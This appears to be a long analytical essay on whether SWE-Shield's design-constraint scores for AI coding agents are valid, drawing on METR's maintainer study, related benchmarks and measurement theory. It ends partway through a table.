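The full model may also do well by relying on spurious features, which Spangher and colleagues define as features that predict the judgement without being part of the quality being measured. In Messick's terms, such features are a source of construct-irrelevant variance. In the pairs of answers that Spangher and colleagues compared from one mathematics forum in the collection, the earlier answer scored higher 67.3% of the time, and the longer answer only 52.9%. An early answer has more time to collect votes, whatever its quality.

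They also looked for spurious features. If a criterion still predicts votes after someone shuffles the words of each text, it is probably measuring vocabulary or length rather than, say, the quality of an argument. If it stops predicting votes among texts from the same period or genre, it is probably a stand-in for period or genre. A language model then classified each feature as describing either the work itself or the circumstances in which people encountered it.

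To check the procedure, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote two criteria that detected the mark, one of them disguised as a point of comic technique. The procedure rejected both, and none of 112 genuine criteria. But the statistical tests alone flagged only 6 of the 68 features that the procedure had classified as spurious, so most of those decisions depend on a language model's classification. For stories, the features classified as spurious include short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation, which some readers would consider part of a writer's style.

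Subtracting the influence of all 70 suspect features lowered the full model's AUC for story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737. The size of the gap then depends on which corrections one accepts:

| Full model | Stated criteria | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.792, no subtraction | 0.665, original search | 43% |
| 0.737, suspect features subtracted | 0.665, original search | 30% |
| 0.792, no subtraction | 0.712, higher ceiling | 27% |
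| 0.737, suspect features subtracted | 0.712, higher ceiling | 11% |

The 11% is probably too low, because the calculation subtracts the suspect features from the full model but not from the stated criteria. The subtraction also removes some real quality, since a longer story can be a better one. In a separate test, Spangher and colleagues added the full model's score to the criteria and the suspect features, which raised the AUC by 0.099. A gap for stories therefore seems well established, but its size is uncertain.

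The subtraction makes an even bigger difference in peer review. For accepted papers, it lowered the full model's score from 0.777 to 0.654, below the 0.668 for the stated criteria, but Spangher and colleagues don't treat that gap as settled. For citations, the full model's score fell from 0.884 to 0.773 but was still higher than that of the original criteria, though the test covered only 478 papers.

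The full model remained ahead on only 3 of the 13 tasks that received this check. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the subtraction is so severe. That is reasonable, but it means this check does not confirm the gaps on those ten tasks. None of the 13 tasks concerns software.

### Choosing by stated criteria

A gap in AUC matters when someone uses the criteria to choose between texts. Spangher and colleagues examined 16 tasks in which people had picked from a group, such as several answers to one question. In 13 tasks, the full model's top choice matched the human choice more often than the top choice under the stated criteria did. When the two top choices differed, the full model's matched the human choice about 1.5 times as often as the criteria's for story upvotes, and 4.4 times as often for citations.

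They then tested what happens when AI-written texts compete for a high score. For each prompt, the pool contained human responses and 18 texts that three language models wrote under different instructions, such as to write casually or with literary ambition. The text the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile on the stated criteria, while the text that scored highest on the stated criteria ranked only at about the 60th percentile under the full model.

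For one prompt, about a necromancer, the stated criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice. About half of it was dialogue, and it received full marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue, which received full marks for voice but none for rising tension or payoff. Across the generated stories, the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice than the stated criteria did. Some of these qualities have names and even criteria, so the difference is partly in how much weight they receive and how well a judge can detect them.

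Spangher and colleagues compare the result with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The experiment gives only modest support for this comparison. Nobody recorded human preferences among the generated texts, so both rankings could be wrong. The full model had learned from texts in which the stated qualities were visible, so some asymmetry was likely from the start. The experiment also selected finished texts instead of training a model to score well, and training could produce a larger or smaller loss.

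### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what the criteria failed to capture, and don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. They test other explanations and find no sign, for example, that the gap depends on how often a field's terms appear in a large collection of training text. Ruling out alternatives makes tacit knowledge more plausible, but an explanation that nobody has tested could still be right.

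Two people also examined texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or an original idea. They could name these properties but found them hard to describe further, and no attempt to turn such observations into criteria closed more than 0.025 of the gap. Originality may also be difficult to capture because a judge sees one text at a time, while the full model has learned from thousands of others in the same collection. A judge who also knew those texts might recognise an original idea without any skill that is hard to describe.

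The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but also the simpler possibility that mass votes depend more on fashion and exposure. A software project usually has few maintainers, so if the pattern holds, their decisions may be easier to state as criteria than the votes of a large forum.

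The result also depends on which model applies the criteria. The main judge was Google's Gemma-4-31B. With the same criteria for stories, the AUC ranged from 0.619 with the weakest judge to 0.660 with Gemma. Programs alone reached 0.612, so the written criteria looked almost worthless with a weak judge. On two other tasks, combining seven judges improved on Gemma by at most 0.005. This suggests a limit to what similar models can add, but all seven had publicly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so a much stronger model might apply the same criteria better. A stronger full model could also detect more in the texts and widen the gap again.

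Individual verdicts varied more than the totals. On the same two tasks, the median correlation between Gemma's scores on a criterion and another judge's ranged from 0.16 to 0.59, depending on the judge and the task. People also apply written rules inconsistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

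The judgements are also proxies for quality. Citations measure attention, and whether a patch is merged depends on the maintainer's priorities as well as the patch. In one version of the pull request data, a project's usual merge rate predicted its decisions with an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for programs and stated criteria. If readers reward a fashionable style and the criteria ignore it, the criteria miss part of what readers prefer, but not necessarily part of what makes a text good.

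### What this means for a benchmark of written rules

SWE-Shield scores patches only against written constraints, so it has no counterpart to the full model. The study suggests that such a benchmark probably leaves out some of what reviewers value, even in software. However, the 8% to 28% range can't simply be applied to SWE-Shield's scores. Its constraints are specific to a project and sometimes to a single decision, so they could capture considerations that general criteria miss.

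Other differences make a larger loss more likely in SWE-Shield. Spangher and colleagues allowed broad criteria, such as the "elegance and beauty" of a mathematical proof, which name a quality and leave the judge to recognise it. SWE-Shield's annotators rejected constraints that were too vague to check. Spangher and colleagues also let a model learn each criterion's weight, while SWE-Shield counts every applicable constraint equally. In SWE-Shield, a single violation decides the result for an issue, so the result depends on individual verdicts, which varied most between judges.

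Adding more criteria would help where the missing considerations just haven't been written down, as it did for stories. But the gains might level off before the criteria covered everything reviewers care about. An agent trained to maximise the score could then improve on the written criteria while staying the same, or even getting worse, on the rest.

Estimating the size of the gap for SWE-Shield would require having experienced reviewers compare whole patches without a list of rules, then testing how well the constraints predict their choices.

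## Do the scores agree with tests and with maintainers' decisions?

Yu and colleagues compared SWE-Shield's design scores with test results and found almost no relationship. They didn't compare the scores with maintainers' decisions about which patches to merge, although that comparison would provide more direct criterion evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected such decisions for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), but it used other projects and had no design scores to compare with the decisions.

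### Scores by agent

Yu and colleagues tested four models on the issues from SWE-bench Pro, all in the same agent framework, SWE-agent. On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, they tested three agents, each with a different framework and model.

| Issues | Agent and model | Pass rate | DSR | DVR | DNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.44% | 41.50% | 39.92% | 18.58% |
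| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.18% | 40.71% | 43.08% | 16.21% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.43% | 39.13% | 41.11% | 19.76% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.69% | 50.20% | 37.15% | 12.65% |
| Verified | Lingxi v1.5, Kimi K2 | 70.25% | 32.64% | 43.39% | 23.97% |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.75% | 39.17% | 36.67% | 24.17% |
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.95% | 42.80% | 36.21% | 20.99% |

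Pass rates on Pro vary by a factor of three, but three of the four models have DSRs within 2.4 points of one another. With about 250 issues per model, each DSR has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is almost 9 points ahead of them.

Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appear in both halves of the table, pass far more tests on Verified than on Pro, but their DSR is 8 and 11 points lower on Verified. A higher pass rate evidently doesn't come with a higher design score, though the drop has no single clear explanation because the projects and frameworks also differ.

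When the rates are recomputed from the table without the Neutral issues, four of the seven agents satisfied every applicable constraint more than half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57% on Pro, and Kimi K2 did worst, at 43% on Verified.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the four models on Pro violate the same constraints. Together the models violated 377 different constraints, and all four violated 35 of them (9.3%). Yu and colleagues suggest that these 35 reflect project-specific knowledge that models don't pick up in training. The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. If there were 1,000 constraints and the models violated them independently at equal rates, the expected number violated by all four would be less than one. But all four models may also violate a constraint because it is faulty or irrelevant to the issue.

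### The test of association

To compare design with correctness, Yu and colleagues sorted each agent's patches into four groups by whether they passed the tests and whether they satisfied their design constraints. They used a chi-squared test to compare the number of patches in each group with the number expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. Cramér's V converts the result to a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

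The seven published values of V range from 0 to 0.1157, and none of the associations is statistically significant at the 5% level. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture "largely orthogonal dimensions of patch quality", meaning that knowing one barely helps predict the other.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Pro are an example of the calculation. The paper reports them as percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of patches if the total is 253. With that total, 108 patches passed the tests and 127 satisfied their constraints. If passing the tests were unrelated to satisfying the constraints, about 54 patches would have done both. The observed number was 57.

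```
expected = 108 × 127 / 253 = 54.2

chi² = Σ (|observed − expected| − 0.5)² / expected = 0.338

V = √(chi² / n) = √(0.338 / 253) = 0.0365
```

The sum runs over all four cells. Subtracting 0.5 is Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for tables of this size that makes a significant result less likely. The result matches the published value.

### Recomputing the cells

The counts and shares below are a recomputation from the published percentages. Yu and colleagues do not report them in this form.

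| Issues and model | Pass, satisfied | Pass, other | Fail, satisfied | Fail, other | Satisfied among passing | Satisfied among failing | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 22 | 93 | 126 | 35% | 42% | 0.0379 |
| Pro, Kimi K2 | 19 | 27 | 84 | 123 | 41% | 41% | 0.0000 |
| Pro, GPT-5 | 35 | 42 | 69 | 107 | 45% | 39% | 0.0497 |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 51 | 70 | 75 | 53% | 48% | 0.0365 |
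| Verified, Kimi K2 | 62 | 108 | 17 | 55 | 36% | 24% | 0.1157 |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 105 | 22 | 41 | 41% | 35% | 0.0422 |
| Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 84 | 103 | 20 | 36 | 45% | 36% | 0.0685 |

The "other" columns, which the paper labels as violations, must also include the Neutral patches, although the paper says that the test leaves these out. For every agent, the four cells add up to 100% of the patches, so none are missing. On Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5's cell for patches that pass the tests and violate a constraint contains 43.75% of the issues, but its total violation rate is only 36.67%. Calculating V from these counts with Yates's correction reproduces all seven published values to four decimal places.

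The published test therefore compares patches that satisfied their constraints with a mix of patches that violated them and Neutral patches, to which no constraint applied. Excluding the Neutral patches could change the result, but the paper doesn't report how many of them passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 32 Neutral patches on Pro. Excluding them would give a V of about 0.05 if they passed at the same rate as its other patches, 0.25 if they all passed, and 0.08 in the opposite direction if they all failed. The association is still most likely small, but Yu and colleagues could settle this by publishing the missing counts.

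The mixture also lowers the shares behind the abstract's statement that "fewer than half of resolved issues are fully design-satisfying", because the totals include Neutral patches. The statement holds for six of the seven agents and for all seven combined (341 of 799, or 43%), but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Pro, where 57 of the 108 passing patches (53%) satisfy every applicable constraint.

The main finding, that passing patches often break design rules, still holds in a weaker form. On Verified, 105 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 177 passing patches are counted as violating a constraint. It has only 58 Neutral patches in total, so even if all of them are among the 105, the judges found a violation in at least 47 passing patches.

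Two other discrepancies are harder to explain. GPT-5's cells contain 104 satisfied patches, or 41.1%, which matches its printed DVR rather than its printed DSR of 39.13%. The two rates may be swapped in the table. The paper also lists 259 issues from Pro and 236 from Verified, but the cells imply 253 for Pro and 240 to 243 for Verified, and the Verified total is more than the benchmark contains. The results may come from a slightly different version of the benchmark.

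### Different from tests, but is it design?

The association may also be a little stronger than the published values. With 250 patches, a statistical test of this kind has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true V of 0.1. All three agents on Verified satisfied their constraints more often when they passed the tests, by 6 to 13 points. V also can't reach 1 when the rates of passing the tests and satisfying the constraints differ widely. Kimi K2 passed the tests on 170 Verified issues and satisfied the constraints on 79, so even if all 79 had been among the 170, V would have been about 0.45.

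Still, the association is too weak for a pass rate to stand in for DSR. This is discriminant evidence, which matters because a design score that closely followed the pass rate would add no information. But it shows only that the two scores differ, not that DSR measures design. Labels assigned to patches by coin toss would also differ from the test results.

SWE-Shield's labels match expert opinion about four times in five, well above chance, but they could still track something other than design, such as how closely a patch resembles the one the project merged. A similarity score would also differ from the pass rate, because two patches can work equally well and look different. Errors by the judges would further weaken the association between the design score and the pass rate, so a noisier design score would look more independent of the tests.

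It isn't obvious how strong the association should be. An agent that misunderstands an issue will probably fail the tests and also choose a poor design, which suggests a moderate positive association. Yu and colleagues made no such prediction, so a V of 0.04 neither supports nor contradicts their reading of the score.

Another design-like measure does agree with tests. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a language model writes criteria for each task after exploring the project's code. The criteria include how well a patch follows the specification and whether it edits only what it should. The ranking of 15 systems by their scores on patches that failed the tests agreed with their ranking by pass rate. This doesn't conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, who compared patches by the same agent rather than different systems. The two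 sets of results do show that "quality beyond the tests" can mean quite different things depending on who writes the criteria.

### Giving agents the rules

When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and had them revise their patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and the other models' rates also fell.

This is some evidence that the score responds to what it is supposed to measure. If the judges' labels had nothing to do with the constraints, telling an agent about the constraints wouldn't have changed its score. But the drop is modest, about 16 issues in 250. If the two rates are treated as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing the same issues before and after would give a more precise estimate, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Every model improved, which makes chance a less likely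 explanation.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of a second attempt, because no group of agents revised its patches without them. A better design would give one group the relevant constraints, give a second group constraints from an unrelated issue, and ask a third group only to improve its patches.

A lower violation rate also doesn't necessarily mean better design, because some constraints may have become Neutral. Yu and colleagues report the violation rate after revision but not the satisfaction rate, so readers can't tell how many violations became satisfied constraints. Test results got worse for every model except GPT-5, whose results improved slightly. Some agents may have broken working code while trying to follow a rule, or some rules may have led them away from behaviour that the tests require.

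The violations that remain after revision are hard to interpret. In one case that Yu and colleagues describe, a constraint required the agent to reuse the project's existing `min` and `max` functions. The agent recognised them in its revised patch but sometimes still used its own version, which is a real failure to apply a known rule. But the judges may have flagged some of the other remaining violations by mistake. A human check of the remaining violations would show which explanation accounts for more of them.

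### What maintainers accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and compared their judgements with test results. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

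The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 reference patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, which humans had written and the maintainers' own projects had approved, so the AI may not be at fault every time they reject its patch. Reviewers differ in taste, standards change, and the maintainers had none of the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request. They may also have missed discussions that had persuaded the original reviewers. On average, they rated the reference patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

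METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this. After the adjustment, the models' average score was still 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply the underlying averages:

```
pass − accept        = 34.9
pass − accept / 0.68 = 24.2

accept ≈ 23%    pass ≈ 58%    accept / 0.68 ≈ 33%
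```

METR summarises this as roughly half of test-passing patches falling short of a merge.

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out its uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have rejected. Let g be the chance that they accept a good patch, f the chance that they accept a bad one, and m the share they accept overall. The true share of good patches is then

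```
s = (m − f) / (g − f)
```

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If maintainers never accept an inadequate patch, as METR's method assumes, 58% of the patches that passed were good enough. If they accept 10% of inadequate patches, only 51% were.

Other choices probably made the gap look larger. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked 27 issues where patches had failed and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to 19%. OpenAI's audit of Verified, published a month earlier, had found many overly strict tests among the harder problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to comments. A request for changes in this study therefore doesn't mean that the patch couldn't have been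 fixed.

The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. METR did rule out bias from maintainers seeing several patches for the same issue, because their decisions became neither harsher nor more lenient during the study.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. Most tasks in Verified take a similar amount of time, so the exact figures depend on extrapolation, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

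Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the program, or for failing to fix the issue. Some patches that passed every test still failed to solve the problem. A study that used all rejections to validate a design score would therefore mix design faults with functional faults that the tests had missed.

METR's breakdown allows one very rough comparison with SWE-Shield, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear in both studies. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and its DSR on SWE-Shield is about 10 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The agreement is encouraging, but with only two models, the two rankings had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck.

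### Evidence on more recent models

The models in both studies are now old. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates up to 16 November 2026, includes no repeat of the maintainer study with newer models.

FrontierCode is the closest substitute because maintainers wrote its criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's acceptance rates, because Cognition selected its tasks for difficulty and awards partial credit for quality.

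One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function, for example to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer required correct use of the function for a pass. Tests of the program's output could not have caught this fault, and it is a plausible reason to hold back a merge.

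Lu, Pan and colleagues state that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the benchmark's criteria, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the benchmark as a test of whether a patch is good enough to merge. Each task's author wrote four solutions of different quality to calibrate the scoring, tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and checked that a valid alternative wouldn't fail. This is strong content evidence but not yet criterion evidence, because the person who wrote the criteria also judged the examples. For criterion evidence, Cognition would have to compare its scores with the decisions of maintainers who reviewed the same patches without having seen the criteria. Cognition reports no such comparison, and as the vendor of a coding agent it has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation.

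*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether newer models write better code or just pass more tests. It compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench. The newer Claude model solved 133 issues and the older one 108. For DeepSeek, the figures were 133 and 79. The researchers then analysed the patches for issues that both models in a pair had solved, using two tools that detect security, reliability and maintainability problems. They found no significant difference in quality for either pair.

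Comparing patches for the same issues is sensible, because newer models also solve harder issues, which may be more difficult to fix cleanly. But it leaves only 71 issues for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. One of the tools found no difference between most pairs of patches, which may mean that the patches were equally good or that small bug fixes rarely trigger its warnings. Neither tool accounts for a project's own conventions, so the study can't show whether newer models have become better at following them.

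### How good a criterion is a merge?

Decisions on real pull requests are far more plentiful than METR's experimental ones, but they depend on much besides the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the changes they closed. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent built up a record in a project, and from 33% to 84% with the project's general willingness to merge agents' work. Accepted changes deleted a larger share of the lines they touched than rejected ones did, but Qi and colleagues detected no difference in the other content they categorized or in the tests.

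A merge didn't guarantee that a change worked. Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged changes, and only 18 produced the claimed improvement. Nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 23 rejected changes, 6 produced the claimed improvement. A merge therefore seems to be some evidence of quality, but Qi and colleagues selected and tested the two groups differently, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

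Maintainers' attitudes to AI also influence their decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. Maintainers gave no reason for most of the dismissals, and the reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me". A sound design score could still fail to predict decisions made on such grounds. METR avoided much of this problem by not telling maintainers where each patch came from, although it acknowledges that they may have recognised a model's style.

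Outcomes after a merge are a useful second criterion. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. However, the later fixes include fixes for ordinary bugs, and a badly designed change may go years without needing a fix.

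*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests maintainability more directly. Either a person or an agent makes the first part of a change, and an agent then builds on it. If the second step succeeds less often after the agent's code than after the human's, the agent's code was harder to build on. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but code that is easy for an agent to extend may not be easy for a human maintainer.

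### The comparison nobody has made

No study appears to have checked whether maintainers are more likely to approve patches with better SWE-Shield results. The easiest first step, which wouldn't require maintainers, would be for Yu and colleagues to run their judges on the reference patches and publish the DSR. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50.20% on Pro would be close to the human level if the reference patches scored 60%, but far below it if they scored 95%. The comparison would somewhat favour the reference patches, because many constraints come from the discussions that shaped them, so a low score for these patches would be especially informative.

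A full validation would resemble METR's study. Researchers would recruit at least two maintainers from each of SWE-Shield's six projects and show them patches without revealing their authors or benchmark scores. All the patches should pass the tests, and someone should confirm that they fix the issue, so that the remaining objections mostly concern design. The sample would include reference patches and agents' patches with each of the benchmark's labels: satisfied, violated and neutral. For each patch, the maintainers would decide whether to merge it, explain why, and note how serious each objection was. They would see the constraints only afterwards, if at all.

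The main result would be the difference in acceptance between satisfied and violating patches. Suppose that maintainers accept 60% of the former and 45% of the latter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the study would need about 170 patches in each group:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170
```

That makes 340 patches, about as many as METR's four maintainers reviewed. The number would need to be somewhat higher if several patches address the same issue, because their results wouldn't be independent.

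Having two maintainers review some of the same patches would show how closely any score could match their decisions. If their decisions correlate at 0.5, even a perfect measure of the standard they share would correlate with one maintainer's decisions at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 between the design score and one maintainer's decisions would then be respectable.

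The study should also compare DSR with simpler predictors, such as patch length or a language model's answer to "Would you merge this?" If the model's answer predicted decisions as well as DSR did, the 1,787 links between issues and rules would add little to the score, though they could still help explain it. DSR should also predict objections about code quality better than objections about bugs. If it predicted both equally well, it would be measuring general competence instead of design.

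Lu, Zeng and colleagues have shown that the people who wrote the code will take part in such work. In a company's internal version of their benchmark, the original developers reviewed the quality criteria for their own tasks and endorsed more than 94% of them. But approving a criterion in the abstract is easier than deciding whether to merge a particular patch, and a maintainer could agree with every criterion and still merge a patch that breaks one.

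## What argument leads from following the rules to having the quality?

Yu and colleagues accept that their rates only approximate design satisfaction, but argue that compliance with a project's explicit constraints is "a necessary condition for producing high-quality patches". If that is true, the rates are informative even though they miss unwritten intentions.

### What a necessary condition establishes

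If compliance is necessary for high quality, a patch that violates any constraint that applies to it isn't high-quality. A patch that complies with all of them could still be poor, because high quality may require other things too.

The argument therefore puts a ceiling on the share of good patches:

```
share of high-quality patches ≤ 1 − DVR
```

The ceiling on the share of high-quality patches is the share that break no constraint. This includes Neutral patches, which DSR leaves out but which may be excellent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest violation rate on the issues from SWE-bench Pro, 37.15%, so at most 62.85% of its patches there were high-quality. On the issues from Verified, the highest ceiling is 63.79%, for Gemini 3 Pro. There is no corresponding floor. Claude's DSR of 50.20% is compatible with a share of good patches near zero, if most compliant patches had other faults, or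 above 60%, if nearly all the compliant and Neutral patches were good.

Test results can lower the ceiling on the share of patches that could be good. If a good patch must also pass the tests, the ceiling is the share that pass and violate no constraints. On Pro, 22.53% of Claude's patches passed and satisfied their constraints. Another 12.65% were Neutral, and an unknown number of those passed. The combined ceiling is therefore between 22.53% and 35.18%, compared with 42.69% from the tests alone. For Gemini 3 Pro on Verified, it is between 34.57% and 55.56%, compared with 76.95%. The design check would rule out many patches that pass the tests. However, passing the tests isn't necessary for quality either, since OpenAI's audits found tests that reject correct patches.

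We can't rank agents by their ceilings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ceiling on Pro is 60.08%, slightly below Claude's, but both ceilings would still hold if 55% of Gemini's patches and 45% of Claude's were good.

The argument works better for screening patches from a single agent. If good patches never violate a constraint, then

```
P(good | no violation) = P(good) / (1 − DVR)
```

If 30% of Claude's patches on Pro are good, a patch without a violation has a 48% chance of being good (0.30 / 0.6285). A maintainer could discard every violating patch without losing a good one, but would still have to read the rest.

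### Merged patches that break the rules

A single high-quality patch that breaks an applicable constraint would refute the claim that compliance is necessary for quality. Yu and colleagues may have found such patches, because they report that some developer-approved patches don't fully comply with the applicable constraints. They don't say how many.

They regard these patches as flawed, and there is a reasonable case for that. Maintainers sometimes merge a mediocre fix because the bug is urgent or nobody has time for another review. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of their own projects' reference patches. A reviewer who comments on one point may also have thought about it more carefully than the person who approved the whole patch.

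But much of the evidence for SWE-Shield's constraints comes from merged patches, which the benchmark uses to decide which suggestions were adopted and which constraints are relevant. If merges are poor evidence of quality, this evidence is weaker too. And if "high-quality" just means "free of design violations", then compliance is necessary by definition, and someone still has to show that each violation makes the code worse. The benchmark's annotators checked whether constraints were specific and relevant, not whether violating them makes the code worse.

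A better reply is that the rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. For example, "reuse the existing helper function" is a sound rule, but a programmer may reasonably ignore it if the project is about to remove that function. SWE-Shield's format partly allows for exceptions, because each option states when it applies. On this reading, a high-quality patch complies with every applicable constraint that no stronger reason overrides, so a merged patch that broke a rule for such a reason is no longer a counterexample.

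Allowing rules to be overridden makes the claim more plausible but the score harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues define constraints as "immovable boundaries", which doesn't fit rules that can be overridden. A judge would have to recognise every reason for overriding a rule, including reasons missing from the written conditions. Constraints can also conflict. Suppose one requires a patch to preserve existing behaviour and another requires invalid input to raise an error. If the existing code silently accepts invalid input, no patch can satisfy both, so even the best possible solution counts as a violation.

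Let x be the share of violating patches that should not count against the agent, because they broke the rule for a good reason or because the judges made a mistake. Assuming that the judges missed no real violations, the ceiling becomes

```
ceiling = 1 − DVR × (1 − x)
```

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Pro, this gives:

| Share of violations that shouldn't count | Ceiling on good patches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62.85% |
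| 10% | 66.57% |
| 25% | 72.14% |
| 50% | 81.43% |

The rate at which the reference patches violate the rules would give a rough idea of x, because maintainers accepted those patches with any violations they contained. Yu and colleagues don't report that rate.

### From a ceiling to a measurement

People who compare agents by DSR want more than a ceiling. They want to conclude that an agent with a score of 50% is better at design than one with 40%. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the assumptions behind such a step a measurement model, which links something unobservable to something observable. In their simplest example, researchers use income i to measure socioeconomic status s by assuming that

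```
s = i
```

This model assigns too low a status to a wealthy artist with a low income. Calling the income figure "socioeconomic status" makes the assumption easy to miss, and calling a rate of compliance "design satisfaction" hides a similar one.

Jacobs and Wallach show how much harm an untested assumption can do. Some American health programmes offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and many choose those patients by predicting the cost of their care. But patients with less access to care cost less, however ill they are, so a model can predict their costs accurately and still underestimate their needs. Researchers found that Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Review comments could mislead in a similar way, because a project whose reviewers comment more has more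 design problems on record, whatever the quality of its code.

Different conclusions from the same score need different amounts of evidence. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compare two conclusions about a system that scores high accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One can reasonably infer that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. Inferring that it has human-expert mathematical reasoning is a much larger step, since reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. They call textbook accuracy, which people can measure directly, a criterion, and they call reasoning a construct.

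Applied to SWE-Shield, their framework separates these claims:

- "This agent will comply with recorded constraints on similar issues." The benchmark measures this directly, so the claim mainly needs evidence that the issues are representative and that the result carries over to new ones.
- "Maintainers will accept more of this agent's patches." This is a different criterion, so someone has to show that DSR predicts acceptance.
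- "This agent is better at software design." This is a claim about a construct, and it needs evidence that the score measures design rather than something that merely accompanies it.

Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a benchmark that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. That is a good reason not to discard SWE-Shield. But the name of its main metric, the design satisfaction rate, suggests the broadest claim, and validity theorists disagree about what would justify that claim.

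### Kane's chain of inferences

The measurement theorist Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. Anyone who proposes an interpretation of a score first writes down every inference between the test performance and the final conclusion, together with the assumptions behind it. They then check whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible. For DSR, the argument would look like this:

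| Inference | Step | Main assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
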